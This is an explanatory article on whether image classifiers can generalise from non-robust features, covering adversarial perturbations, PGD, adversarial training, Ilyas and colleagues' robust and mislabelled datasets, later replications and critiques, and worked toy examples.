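# Can image classifiers generalise from non-robust features alone? The experiments and what they show

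## Adversarial perturbations and the definition of a non-robust feature

A non-robust feature is a pattern in an image that helps predict what the image shows, but that a change too small for a person to notice can erase or reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT formally defined the term in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They also built training sets designed so that only such patterns predicted the right class. Classifiers trained on these sets still recognised ordinary photographs far more accurately than chance. Other researchers have since disputed what the result means and looked for its limits.

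### Image classifiers and two datasets

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Here it is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through a set of labelled images many times in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training.

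Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) with 1,000 test images each, so random guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, has larger images and coarser labels. ImageNet is a database of photographs, usually used in research in a version with 1,000 classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the restricted version, which keeps some of those classes and merges them into broad groups. Ilyas and colleagues used nine groups: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They chose the subset because training a model to resist attacks on all of ImageNet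 was too hard and took too much computation.

Guessing evenly among Restricted ImageNet's nine groups gives about 11% accuracy, but this is a rather low baseline because the groups are very uneven. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, according to *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), so if the test set includes all of them, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores about 58%. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because its classes are equal in size.

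### How small the perturbations are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. Researchers limit its size with a number ε and measure size in two main ways. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. An L2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few places, while an L-infinity limit caps every value separately.

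A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. This is about 2.3 steps on the scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255 that image files usually use. Their limit for Restricted ImageNet was 3, which is about 0.008 per value, or about two steps, at the usual crop of 224 by 224 pixels.

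Such changes can drastically reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy. The standard model of Ilyas and colleagues, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50, classified 95.25% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 4.49% under attack at ε = 0.25 and to zero at ε = 0.5.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their study of robustness. Training computes how the loss changes as the parameters change and holds the images fixed. PGD holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes as the pixels change. For an L-infinity limit, each step is

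x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ stands for the parameters, y is the correct label and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The symbol Π is the projection: after each step, the algorithm moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it has grown longer.

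A targeted version of the attack lowers the loss for a class the attacker picks, rather than raising the loss for the correct label. A picture of a dog, for example, moves towards whatever the model treats as "cat". Ilyas and colleagues used this version to make their mislabelled training images.

PGD can fail to find a perturbation that exists, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

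Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and δ is the perturbation. In practice, the algorithm runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size ε/5, so every update needs several extra passes through the network. Their adversarially trained model had 70.90% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where the standard model had 0%. On unmodified images it scored 90.83%, more than four points below the standard model.

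Training a model to resist invisible changes lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. One explanation, based on the 2019 definitions, is that adversarial training prevents the model from using some patterns that help it classify those images. If perturbations only exploited mistakes in the standard model, we might expect a model without those mistakes to be at least as accurate.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

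For simplicity, the definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that maps an image to a number. It might measure how furry the image looks, or something no person could describe. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, which makes features comparable.

- **Usefulness** is E[ y · f(x) ], the correlation between the feature and the correct label. A feature is useful if this is above zero. (If it is below zero, the feature −f is useful instead.)
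- **Robust usefulness** is E[ inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that an attacker can force by perturbing the image, so this is the correlation that survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image.

A robust feature is a useful feature whose robust usefulness is also above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but negative robust usefulness, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

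A toy dataset with two numbers per "image" shows the difference between a robust and a non-robust feature. Let the first coordinate equal the label y and the second equal 0.1y, and let an attacker change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. The first coordinate has variance 1 and its usefulness is 1. The attacker can move it 0.2 towards the wrong class, which leaves a robust usefulness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Scaling the second coordinate to variance 1 gives the feature f(x) = 10x₂, whose usefulness is also 1. But the attacker can move x₂ from 0.1y to −0.1y, which changes the feature from y to −y and makes its robust usefulness −1.

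Without an attacker, then, either coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy. With one, the first still does and the second is wrong every time.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a general rule for features that are weighted sums of pixel values. Robust usefulness equals usefulness minus ε times the ratio of how far an allowed perturbation can move the feature to how much the feature varies across the data. In the toy dataset, this ratio is 1 for the first coordinate and 10 for the second, which again gives robust usefulness of 0.8 and −1. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on ε, the limit on perturbation size. At ε = 0.05, the second coordinate would have a robust usefulness of 0.5 and would count as robust.

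Real images are noisier than this, and a faint pattern in one pixel gives little information about the class. Tsipras and colleagues had already shown that many faint patterns together can predict the class well. In their model, one coordinate matches the label y 95% of the time, and each of a large number d of further coordinates equals ηy plus random noise of variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each faint coordinate alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging them cancels most of the noise. The average is centred at 0.03 on the correct side with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable coordinate. An attacker who can shift every faint coordinate by 0.06 moves the centre to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the accuracy drops below 1%.

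Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on this data, any classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy once the attacker can shift each coordinate by 2η. Their example shows that if photographs contained patterns of this kind, the patterns would be worth learning, and adversarial training would lower standard accuracy by stopping the classifier from using them. The example is artificial, so it does not establish that photographs contain such patterns.

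Ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using non-robust features. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features, and the loss depends only on how well that sum matches the label. For a deep network, the features are the outputs of the next-to-last layer, which feed a final linear classifier. Whether a feature looks like an ear or like static makes no difference to the loss. The line between robust and non-robust features depends on the perturbation limit, which people choose to match what they fail to notice. Ilyas and colleagues develop this point in a model with two Gaussian classes, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the attacker's measure of distance.

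The definition is broader than the intuition behind it because, as Goh pointed out, it also covers a robust, useful feature contaminated with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas et al. answered this objection with one of their mislabelled datasets.

### Bugs or features

Before 2019, many researchers attributed adversarial examples to statistical accidents in the training data or to the high dimension of images. On that view, a perturbation exploits a fault in a particular model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes such faults, or "bugs", as "aberrations in the classifier that are not intrinsic properties of the data distribution". A perturbation that makes a classifier label a dog "cat" would then have nothing to do with cats. On the rival view, the perturbation alters "features", which are patterns that do distinguish cats from dogs in real photographs, so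 relying on them improves the model's accuracy.

The two views suggest different remedies. If perturbations exploit bugs, then better models, such as ones that overfit less, might become robust without any special effort. If they exploit features, a better model may learn the same patterns and be just as easy to fool, so developers have to stop it from using them. The features view also holds that separately trained models learn similar patterns from similar data, which explains why perturbations often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed for one model also fools another.

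Adversarial examples can come from both bugs and useful non-robust features, and Nakkiran argues that they do. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some may come from bugs. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and account for at least part of the vulnerability.

Researchers can test the two views by training a new model, starting from random parameters, on images in which perturbations supply the only patterns that point to the right class, and then having it classify ordinary images. A successful attack is not enough to distinguish the views, because it shows only that the model's output is sensitive to certain changes, which is expected under both. A standard model's accuracy is not enough either, because a photograph of a cat contains ears and whiskers along with any faint patterns, and the model could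 be using either.

Engstrom and colleagues describe what would happen if perturbations were purely bugs. Suppose the original model gives a large weight to some quantity that is unrelated to the class in natural images. An attacker can push an image towards "cat" by raising that quantity slightly. A new model trained on such images, all labelled "cat", learns to associate the quantity with cats, but does no better than chance on real photographs. If the perturbation instead adds patterns that real cats have, the new model learns to associate those patterns with cats and should score above chance on unaltered photographs.

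In these experiments, "generalise" refers only to accuracy on the original, unmodified test images with their original labels. In most machine learning, it refers to accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Here, however, researchers have altered the training images, and many carry labels that a person would call wrong. A model could classify new altered images correctly and still score 10% on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

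## Splitting a dataset into a robust and a non-robust version

Testing what a classifier can learn from non-robust features alone requires training images in which only those features predict the label. Photographs contain both robust and non-robust features, and nobody has a list of either, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained models to separate them. An adversarially trained model should rely mostly on robust features, so images that keep only the features it uses should form a robust version of the dataset. The same procedure with a standard model should produce a non-robust version.

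### How the construction works

Let g(x) be the list of the trained network's features for an image x, that is, the outputs of its penultimate (next-to-last) layer. This list is known as the image's representation. For each training image x with label y, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a second image, x₀, at random from the training set, regardless of the class of x.
2. Measure the distance between the two representations, ‖g(x₀) − g(x)‖₂, and compute how each pixel value of x₀ affects it.
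3. Move the pixels a short, fixed distance in the direction that brings the representations closer, keep every value between 0 and 1, and repeat. For CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps of L2 length 0.1.
4. Save the final image, x_r, with the label y of the target image x.

The steps resemble a PGD attack, but no ε limits the total change. A thousand steps of 0.1 could in principle move an image an L2 distance of 100, which is 200 times the 0.5 allowed in the attacks.

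Suppose the target is a cat and the starting image is a truck. With a robust model as the filter, the image has to change visibly before its representation matches the cat's, and the result looks something like a cat. With a standard model, much smaller changes are enough, so the result tends to still look like a truck, though it is labelled "cat".

The goal, in the notation of the 2019 definitions, is a new dataset in which

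E[ y · f(x_r) ] equals E[ y · f(x) ] for every feature f that the model uses, and 0 for every other feature.

Matching the representations preserves the features that the model uses. The random starting image is meant to make the other features useless for predicting the label. If the starting image shows a truck, traces of its wheels, its background and any faint patterns typical of trucks remain in an image labelled "cat". But the starting image is chosen independently of the label, so across the whole dataset these traces are no more common with one label than with another, and learning them does not help a new classifier.

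Ilyas and colleagues state that this reasoning assumes the search does not affect features it isn't directly optimising. They could not enforce this assumption because they had no access to those features.

The earlier toy dataset, with its robust coordinate x₁ = y and non-robust coordinate x₂ = 0.1y, shows how the assumption can fail. If the robust model's only feature is x₁, the search changes x₁ and leaves x₂ as it was in the starting image, so the split is perfect.

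Now suppose the feature is x₁ + 0.1x₂. The model is still robust, because its output is 1.01y and an attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.2 can change the output by at most 0.22. But every gradient step moves the point in the direction (1, 0.1), which changes x₂ as well as x₁. A search that starts at (−1, −0.1) for a point with the same representation as (1, 0.1) ends at exactly (1, 0.1). The "robust" dataset is identical to the original and still contains the non-robust feature, because the robust model gave that feature a small weight.

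### Results on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on each version and tested them on the original test set. They also built versions by starting from random noise instead of a photograph, which took 10,000 steps per image.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
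| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |

Training on the robust dataset instead of the original images raised robust accuracy at 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%, with no adversarial training of the new model. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is also a property of the dataset and is not necessarily tied to standard training. The non-robust dataset, the control, was made with the same optimisation from random starting images. Models trained on it had almost no robustness, so the procedure alone doesn't make models robust.

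Training on the robust dataset lowers standard accuracy by about ten points. The resulting classifier is also less robust than an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracy 34 points lower at a perturbation size of 0.25 and 49 points lower at 0.5.

Starting from noise produced robust images that resembled the originals and raised robust accuracy at 0.5 by more than seven points. The non-robust images did not resemble the originals, and standard accuracy fell to 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these images may be too unlike the photographs in the test set.

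To find out where robustness is lost, they took one model trained on the robust dataset and measured its accuracy under attack at L2 0.25 on three sets of images. Accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on a robust test set made by applying the same construction to the test photographs, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set. The first drop, about 15 points, is a generalisation gap, meaning the model is less robust on new images of the same kind than on its training images. The second, about 14 points, comes from distribution shift, because real photographs differ from the altered images.

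Ilyas and colleagues describe the experiment as a form of distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another. The altered images are unlikely to transfer a direct copy of the old model's parameters, because the results were the same when the new model had a different architecture. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, saw the same trend with two other architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on the released robust dataset, which came from a ResNet-50.

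Wang and Horne also mixed robust and ordinary images within each training batch. Even a 10% share of robust images greatly increased robust accuracy. With 90% robust images, accuracy on unmodified photographs was only about four points below that of a model trained entirely on ordinary ones. The gain in robust accuracy is somewhat hard to explain if robustness comes from removing features, since the ordinary images still contain all of theirs. Training on the robust images may discourage reliance on fragile patterns, because the patterns left over from the starting image often point to a class other than the label.

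### Stronger and different attacks

A model can seem robust only because the attack is weak, so Ilyas and colleagues checked for this. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, tried a different attack loss and searched over step sizes. Accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 0.25 never dropped by more than two points and levelled off at 48.27%. But both attacks follow the gradient. If small changes to the pixels hardly change the loss, the gradient is close to zero and these attacks have no direction to follow, however many steps they take.

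Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, reported this problem. They had been building robust datasets differently, with an algorithm that adjusts the training images directly to improve accuracy under attack. The algorithm uses kernel regression, whose predictions have an explicit formula in terms of the training data, so it can compute how each training pixel affects the result. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the algorithm raised the robust accuracy of a kernel classifier from 0.07% to 42.94% and lowered its standard accuracy by less than one percentage point.

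The gain persisted against gradient-based attacks, but the models did poorly against attacks that don't depend on the gradient. Tsilivis and colleagues found near-zero gradients in these models and then in models trained on the 2019 robust dataset, which also failed once the perturbations were large enough.

The usual safeguard against this kind of error is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that need no hand-set parameters with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. A model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four. Combining attacks helps because some models withstand one attack completely but fail against another. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard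 of robust models, uses it to rank them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied AutoAttack to classifiers trained on robust datasets. Accuracy fell to about 19% with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% under a 1,000-step PGD attack and 12.37% under AutoAttack. They concluded that good robustness is hard to get from robust features alone.

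AutoAttack is not the main reason the numbers are low. Ilyas and colleagues had already measured only 21.85% at L2 0.5 with ordinary PGD, and in the direct comparison at 4/255, PGD gave a figure only two points higher than AutoAttack did. So near-zero gradients explain little of the robustness that Li and colleagues measured.

The experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest why Tsilivis and colleagues got a worse result. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier team trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping, cropping or recolouring images during training. Adding flips, crops and colour changes raised robust accuracy at L2 0.5 under AutoAttack from 8.24% to 20.76%, while standard accuracy rose by less than five points. Some of the robustness therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the data.

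Other researchers found that networks trained on the robust dataset lost their robustness under larger perturbations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, trained on the released dataset and measured 39% to 41% accuracy at L2 0.3, depending on the network, which fits the 2019 results, but 0.0% at L-infinity 8/255. Wang and Horne found that training on the dataset helped against weak L-infinity attacks but failed at 8/255.

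That limit is a much harder test than the original one, though. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used to train their robust model. A dataset built with that model can hardly make a classifier resistant to perturbations this large.

Training on the robust dataset gave no protection against rotated images either. When Wang and Horne let an attacker rotate test images by up to 30 degrees, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images had 36.77% accuracy and one trained on the robust dataset had 24.94%. The second model was ten points less accurate before the attack, but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy. "Robust" here means robust to small pixel changes of the kind used to train the filter.

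### Non-robust features in the robust dataset

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a model adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, which makes 8/255 a fairer test. They used a 100-step targeted PGD attack, and the table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unmodified images | L-infinity 3/255 | L-infinity 5/255 | L-infinity 8/255 |
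|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |

Training on the robust dataset greatly improved accuracy under attack at 3/255, but at 8/255 accuracy was only 2.0%, the same as for a model trained on the non-robust dataset. Plain PGD was enough to cause this drop, so the result doesn't depend on an attack that gets around hidden gradients. The attack was also targeted, which means it had to reach one particular wrong class. That is usually harder than reaching any wrong class, so these figures may well overstate the models' robustness. The drop was less severe on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where training on the robust dataset gave 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training and 4.0% for standard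 training.

The gap has two plausible explanations. The new model may have learned robust features but also have blind spots specific to its parameters, which adversarial training would have removed. Or it may have learned non-robust features, in which case the dataset must still contain them.

Crawford and colleagues expected successful perturbations to exploit blind spots in the individual model, but found evidence that they alter patterns such models generally learn. They checked whether each successful perturbation also changed the predictions of separately trained copies of the model. At 8/255, only about 10% left the copies' predictions nearly unchanged, so blind spots can't account for the collapse at that size. At 3/255 the share was about 40%, so blind spots do seem to matter for small perturbations.

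They then applied the 2019 construction to the new model's penultimate layer. If the model had learned robust features, matching its representation should have forced visible changes to the images, as it does with an adversarially trained model. Most images still resembled their starting photographs, much like those in the non-robust dataset. The team judged this by eye and reported no measure of similarity, so the evidence is weaker than that from the test with copies, but it supports the same conclusion.

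Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a model learns from it. If a robust feature is made up of many smaller, fragile patterns, images that preserve the feature also preserve the patterns, and standard training can then pick up the patterns separately. In the toy example, the robust model puts a small weight on the fragile coordinate, so that coordinate stays in the dataset built from the model, and a new model trained on the dataset can give it any weight.

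### Entangled patterns

The idea that robust features contain non-robust ones comes partly from Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They asked what non-robust features respond to in an image. These features might respond to statistical artefacts unrelated to the visible object, or to small parts of things that people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose or the whiskers of a cat. A robust feature might respond to the shape of the whole dog, and a non-robust one to the nose texture alone. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled.

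They tested a classifier that should have learned only non-robust features on images that should contain only robust ones. The classifier had been trained on a random-target dataset, in which each image is perturbed towards a random class and labelled with that class. To make the test images, they applied the 2019 construction to the CIFAR-10 test set, using robust models trained at several values of ε. If the two kinds of feature responded to separate patterns, these images would contain none of the patterns the classifier had learned, and it would score about 10%, which is chance.

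| Classifier trained on | Ordinary test images | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-target dataset | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Shifted-target dataset | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The classifier scored more than twice that on every set. But a perturbation can add a weak robust signal for its target class, so the classifier may have learned a few robust features. The shifted-target dataset controls for this leakage. It gives all images of one class the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on robust features would consistently mislabel ordinary images and score below 10%.

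The classifier trained on the shifted-target dataset stayed above 10% accuracy throughout, but only by one to four points. Springer and colleagues treat its accuracy as a lower bound on what entangled features can explain. The margin is larger than chance variation in a test set of 10,000 images would produce, though retraining the network could shift a result by a point or so.

In the same test on small versions of the nine Restricted ImageNet groups, the classifiers scored 24% to 31% after random-target training and 22% to 24% after shifted-target training, against a chance level of 11%. The margins are larger, but if the groups in the test set were still uneven in size, a classifier could beat 11% just by predicting "dog" more often.

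The test images in this experiment were constructed in the same way as the robust dataset. If that method carries over fragile patterns, the classifier may have recognised those. Springer and colleagues would then have found leftover fragile patterns in the images rather than non-robust features that respond to parts of robust ones. These two explanations are hard to tell apart when splitting a dataset, and both contradict the assumption that changing the features a robust model uses leaves all other features unchanged.

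Another result is consistent with the features being entangled. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 79.9% accuracy on test images built with a slightly robust model (ε = 1/16), but only 58.3% on images built with another standard model. So it shared more features with the slightly robust model than with one trained the same way. Springer and colleagues suggest that many different fragile patterns can substitute for one robust feature. Two standard models may rely on different fragile patterns while both still respond to the robust feature.

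### What is left of the split

The robust dataset does not isolate robust features, but standard training on it still produces a more robust model. At L-infinity 3/255, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% in the 2026 replication. Some robustness at L2 0.5 also survived AutoAttack, whereas the original standard model had none even under PGD. Neither the network nor the loss function contains a defence, so the altered images must be responsible. This supports the claim that vulnerability depends partly on the data. The stronger claim that a model becomes robust once its training data contain only robust features remains untested, because nobody has shown that this construction can produce such data.

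The two versions combined also do not preserve everything in the original dataset. Wang and colleagues trained one branch of a network on the robust dataset and another on the non-robust one. Together, the branches reached 86.8% standard accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a comparable network with ordinary training. They attribute the difference to the pixel optimisation destroying details.

The non-robust dataset is the more relevant of the two for learning from non-robust features alone, and its main result has held up. Models trained on it had 87.68% standard accuracy in 2019, about 82% in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 81.5% in the replication by Crawford and colleagues. But the original construction doesn't limit how much the pixels may change. The images usually look like their starting photographs, but they could still contain visible traces of the labelled class. Ruling that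 out requires a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, which Ilyas and colleagues used for their random-target and shifted-target datasets.

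## Training on perturbed images labelled with the wrong class

In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. They limited each change to the size of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, so to a person the images look like normal photographs with mostly or entirely wrong labels. Classifiers trained from scratch on these sets still recognised many unmodified test photographs correctly.

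### Building the two datasets

The procedure starts with a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on the original images, called the source model here. For each training image x with label y, it does the following:

1. Choose a target class t. For the random-target dataset, draw t uniformly from all C classes. For the shifted-target dataset, take the next class in a fixed order, t = (y + 1) mod C, so that the last class moves to the first.
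2. Run targeted PGD on x to lower the source model's loss for class t. This takes 100 steps of L2 length 0.1, within a limit ε of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
3. Save the perturbed image with the label t and discard y.

A new classifier is then trained from scratch on the saved pairs, with the ordinary loss and no adversarial training. Unperturbed images appear only in the test.

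Anything the new classifier learns about the target classes from the perturbations must come through the source model. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) therefore treats the experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors.

In CIFAR-10's usual class order, the shift relabels airplanes as automobiles, cats as deer, dogs as frogs and trucks as airplanes. All 5,000 training photographs of cats get the label "deer". The random-target dataset spreads the same 5,000 photographs evenly over the ten labels, and about 500 keep the label "cat".

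Allowing the true class as a target makes the label independent of what the photograph shows. If the procedure excluded the true class, a picture of a cat would be slight evidence against the label "cat", and visible features would be weakly misleading instead of uninformative.

### What robust features predict in each dataset

A perturbation within the limit can weaken a robust feature but can't reverse it on average. The perturbed cat image still shows ears and whiskers, and a person still sees a cat. But the source model now confidently classifies the image as a deer, so Ilyas and colleagues reason that the perturbation must have changed some non-robust features to indicate deer.

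In the dataset with random targets, a cat's ears and whiskers predict almost nothing about the label, because cats appear equally often under every label. In the dataset with shifted targets, they predict "deer" perfectly, so a classifier that relied entirely on such features would score close to 0% on the test set.

Ilyas and colleagues wrote these aims as conditions on the correlation between each feature and the newly assigned label:

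| Feature in the original data | Random targets | Shifted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Robust | Zero | Negative |
| Not useful | Zero | Any value |

Under shifted targets, a feature that is useless on the original data can have any correlation with the target label, because learning it gives no advantage on the original test set. The procedure only approximates these conditions, since it uses the source model in place of direct access to the features.

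Shifted targets are a harder test than random targets. A classifier can fit the shifted training set using the visible objects alone, the faint patterns alone or any mixture of the two, but only the faint patterns help it on the test set. With random targets, the visible objects don't predict the training labels.

### Accuracy on unmodified test images

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
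|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Both results are far too high to be luck, since chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The shifted-target result is more surprising, because every training label is wrong and a classifier that relied on the visible content of the images would learn the wrong answers.

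Overall accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because it depends mostly on how well the classifier recognises dogs, so it may be a poor measure of performance on the smaller groups. Always answering "dog" could score about 58%, only six points below the shifted-target result. However, the training labels give the classifier no reason to favour dogs, since random targets make all nine labels equally common and the shift gives every dog photograph the label of another group.

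A balanced dataset avoids this problem. Park, Wei and colleagues (*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, 2021) repeated the random-target experiment on ImageNet-M10, which has ten groups of six ImageNet classes each. Their classifiers reached between 74.5% and 78.7% accuracy, depending on the perturbation limit, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training. The high random-target accuracy on larger photographs therefore doesn't depend on a disproportionate number of dog images.

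Other teams reproduced the CIFAR-10 results. With random targets, Park and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy at an L2 limit of 1, and Crawford and colleagues measured 62.0%. Results with shifted targets vary more. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4%, Nakkiran got 33.2% with a ResNet-18 and a larger L2 limit, and the classifier that Springer and colleagues used in their entanglement test got 21.9%. Some variation is expected when two sets of features compete, because the architecture and training settings can affect which set the classifier relies on.

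Ilyas and colleagues chose their training settings by searching over learning rates, batch sizes and similar options. Such a search can favour settings that suit one test set by chance, especially a test set that researchers have used for a decade. To check for this, they tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs collected by Recht and colleagues. The random-target classifier scored 55% and the shifted-target classifier 44%. Ordinary classifiers also lose accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, following a regular trend, and both of these classifiers scored above that trend.

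Researchers also have to choose when to stop training. In early stopping, they hold back some training images for validation and stop once accuracy on those images no longer improves. Here the held-back images would carry the same artificial labels as the rest, so accuracy on them would not predict accuracy on real photographs with true labels. Ilyas and colleagues had no legitimate way to pick the best stopping point, so in their comparison of source models they reported accuracy at the last iteration, even when it had been higher earlier. Park and colleagues reported the best test accuracy from their search over settings, which makes their figures slightly favourable.

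### An example with 201 coordinates

A small linear example shows how a classifier trained on wrong labels can still predict correctly. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each input has one strong coordinate equal to y and 200 weak coordinates equal to 0.1y, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. As in the earlier toy dataset, the strong coordinate is a robust feature and each weak one is non-robust.

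The learning rule sets the weight of each coordinate to the average, over the training set, of the label times that coordinate. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sign of the total.

On the original data, the strong coordinate gets weight 1 and each weak one gets 0.1. A clean input with y = 1 has the score

1 × 1 + 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 + 2 = 3.

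The attack lowers every coordinate by 0.2, so the strong one becomes 0.8 and each weak one becomes −0.1. The score is now

1 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8 − 2 = −1.2,

and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

With two classes, the shifted target is always the other class, so the attacked input above, (0.8, −0.1, −0.1, …), enters the new training set with the label −1. Multiplying the input by its label gives −0.8 for the strong coordinate and +0.1 for each weak one. Inputs from the other class give the same products, so these are the new classifier's weights. The sign is wrong for the strong coordinate and correct for the weak ones.

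With random targets, the attack pushes half of the inputs towards the other class, which gives the same products, −0.8 and 0.1. The other half keep their own class as the target, and the attack pushes them further into it. An input with y = 1 becomes (1.2, 0.3, 0.3, …) with the label +1, which gives products of 1.2 and 0.3. The average product is 0.2 for both the strong coordinate and each weak one.

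| Training data | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Score of a clean input with y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Shifted targets | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 + 2 = 1.2 |
| Random targets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 |

All three classifiers label clean inputs correctly, even though every label in the shifted-target set is wrong.

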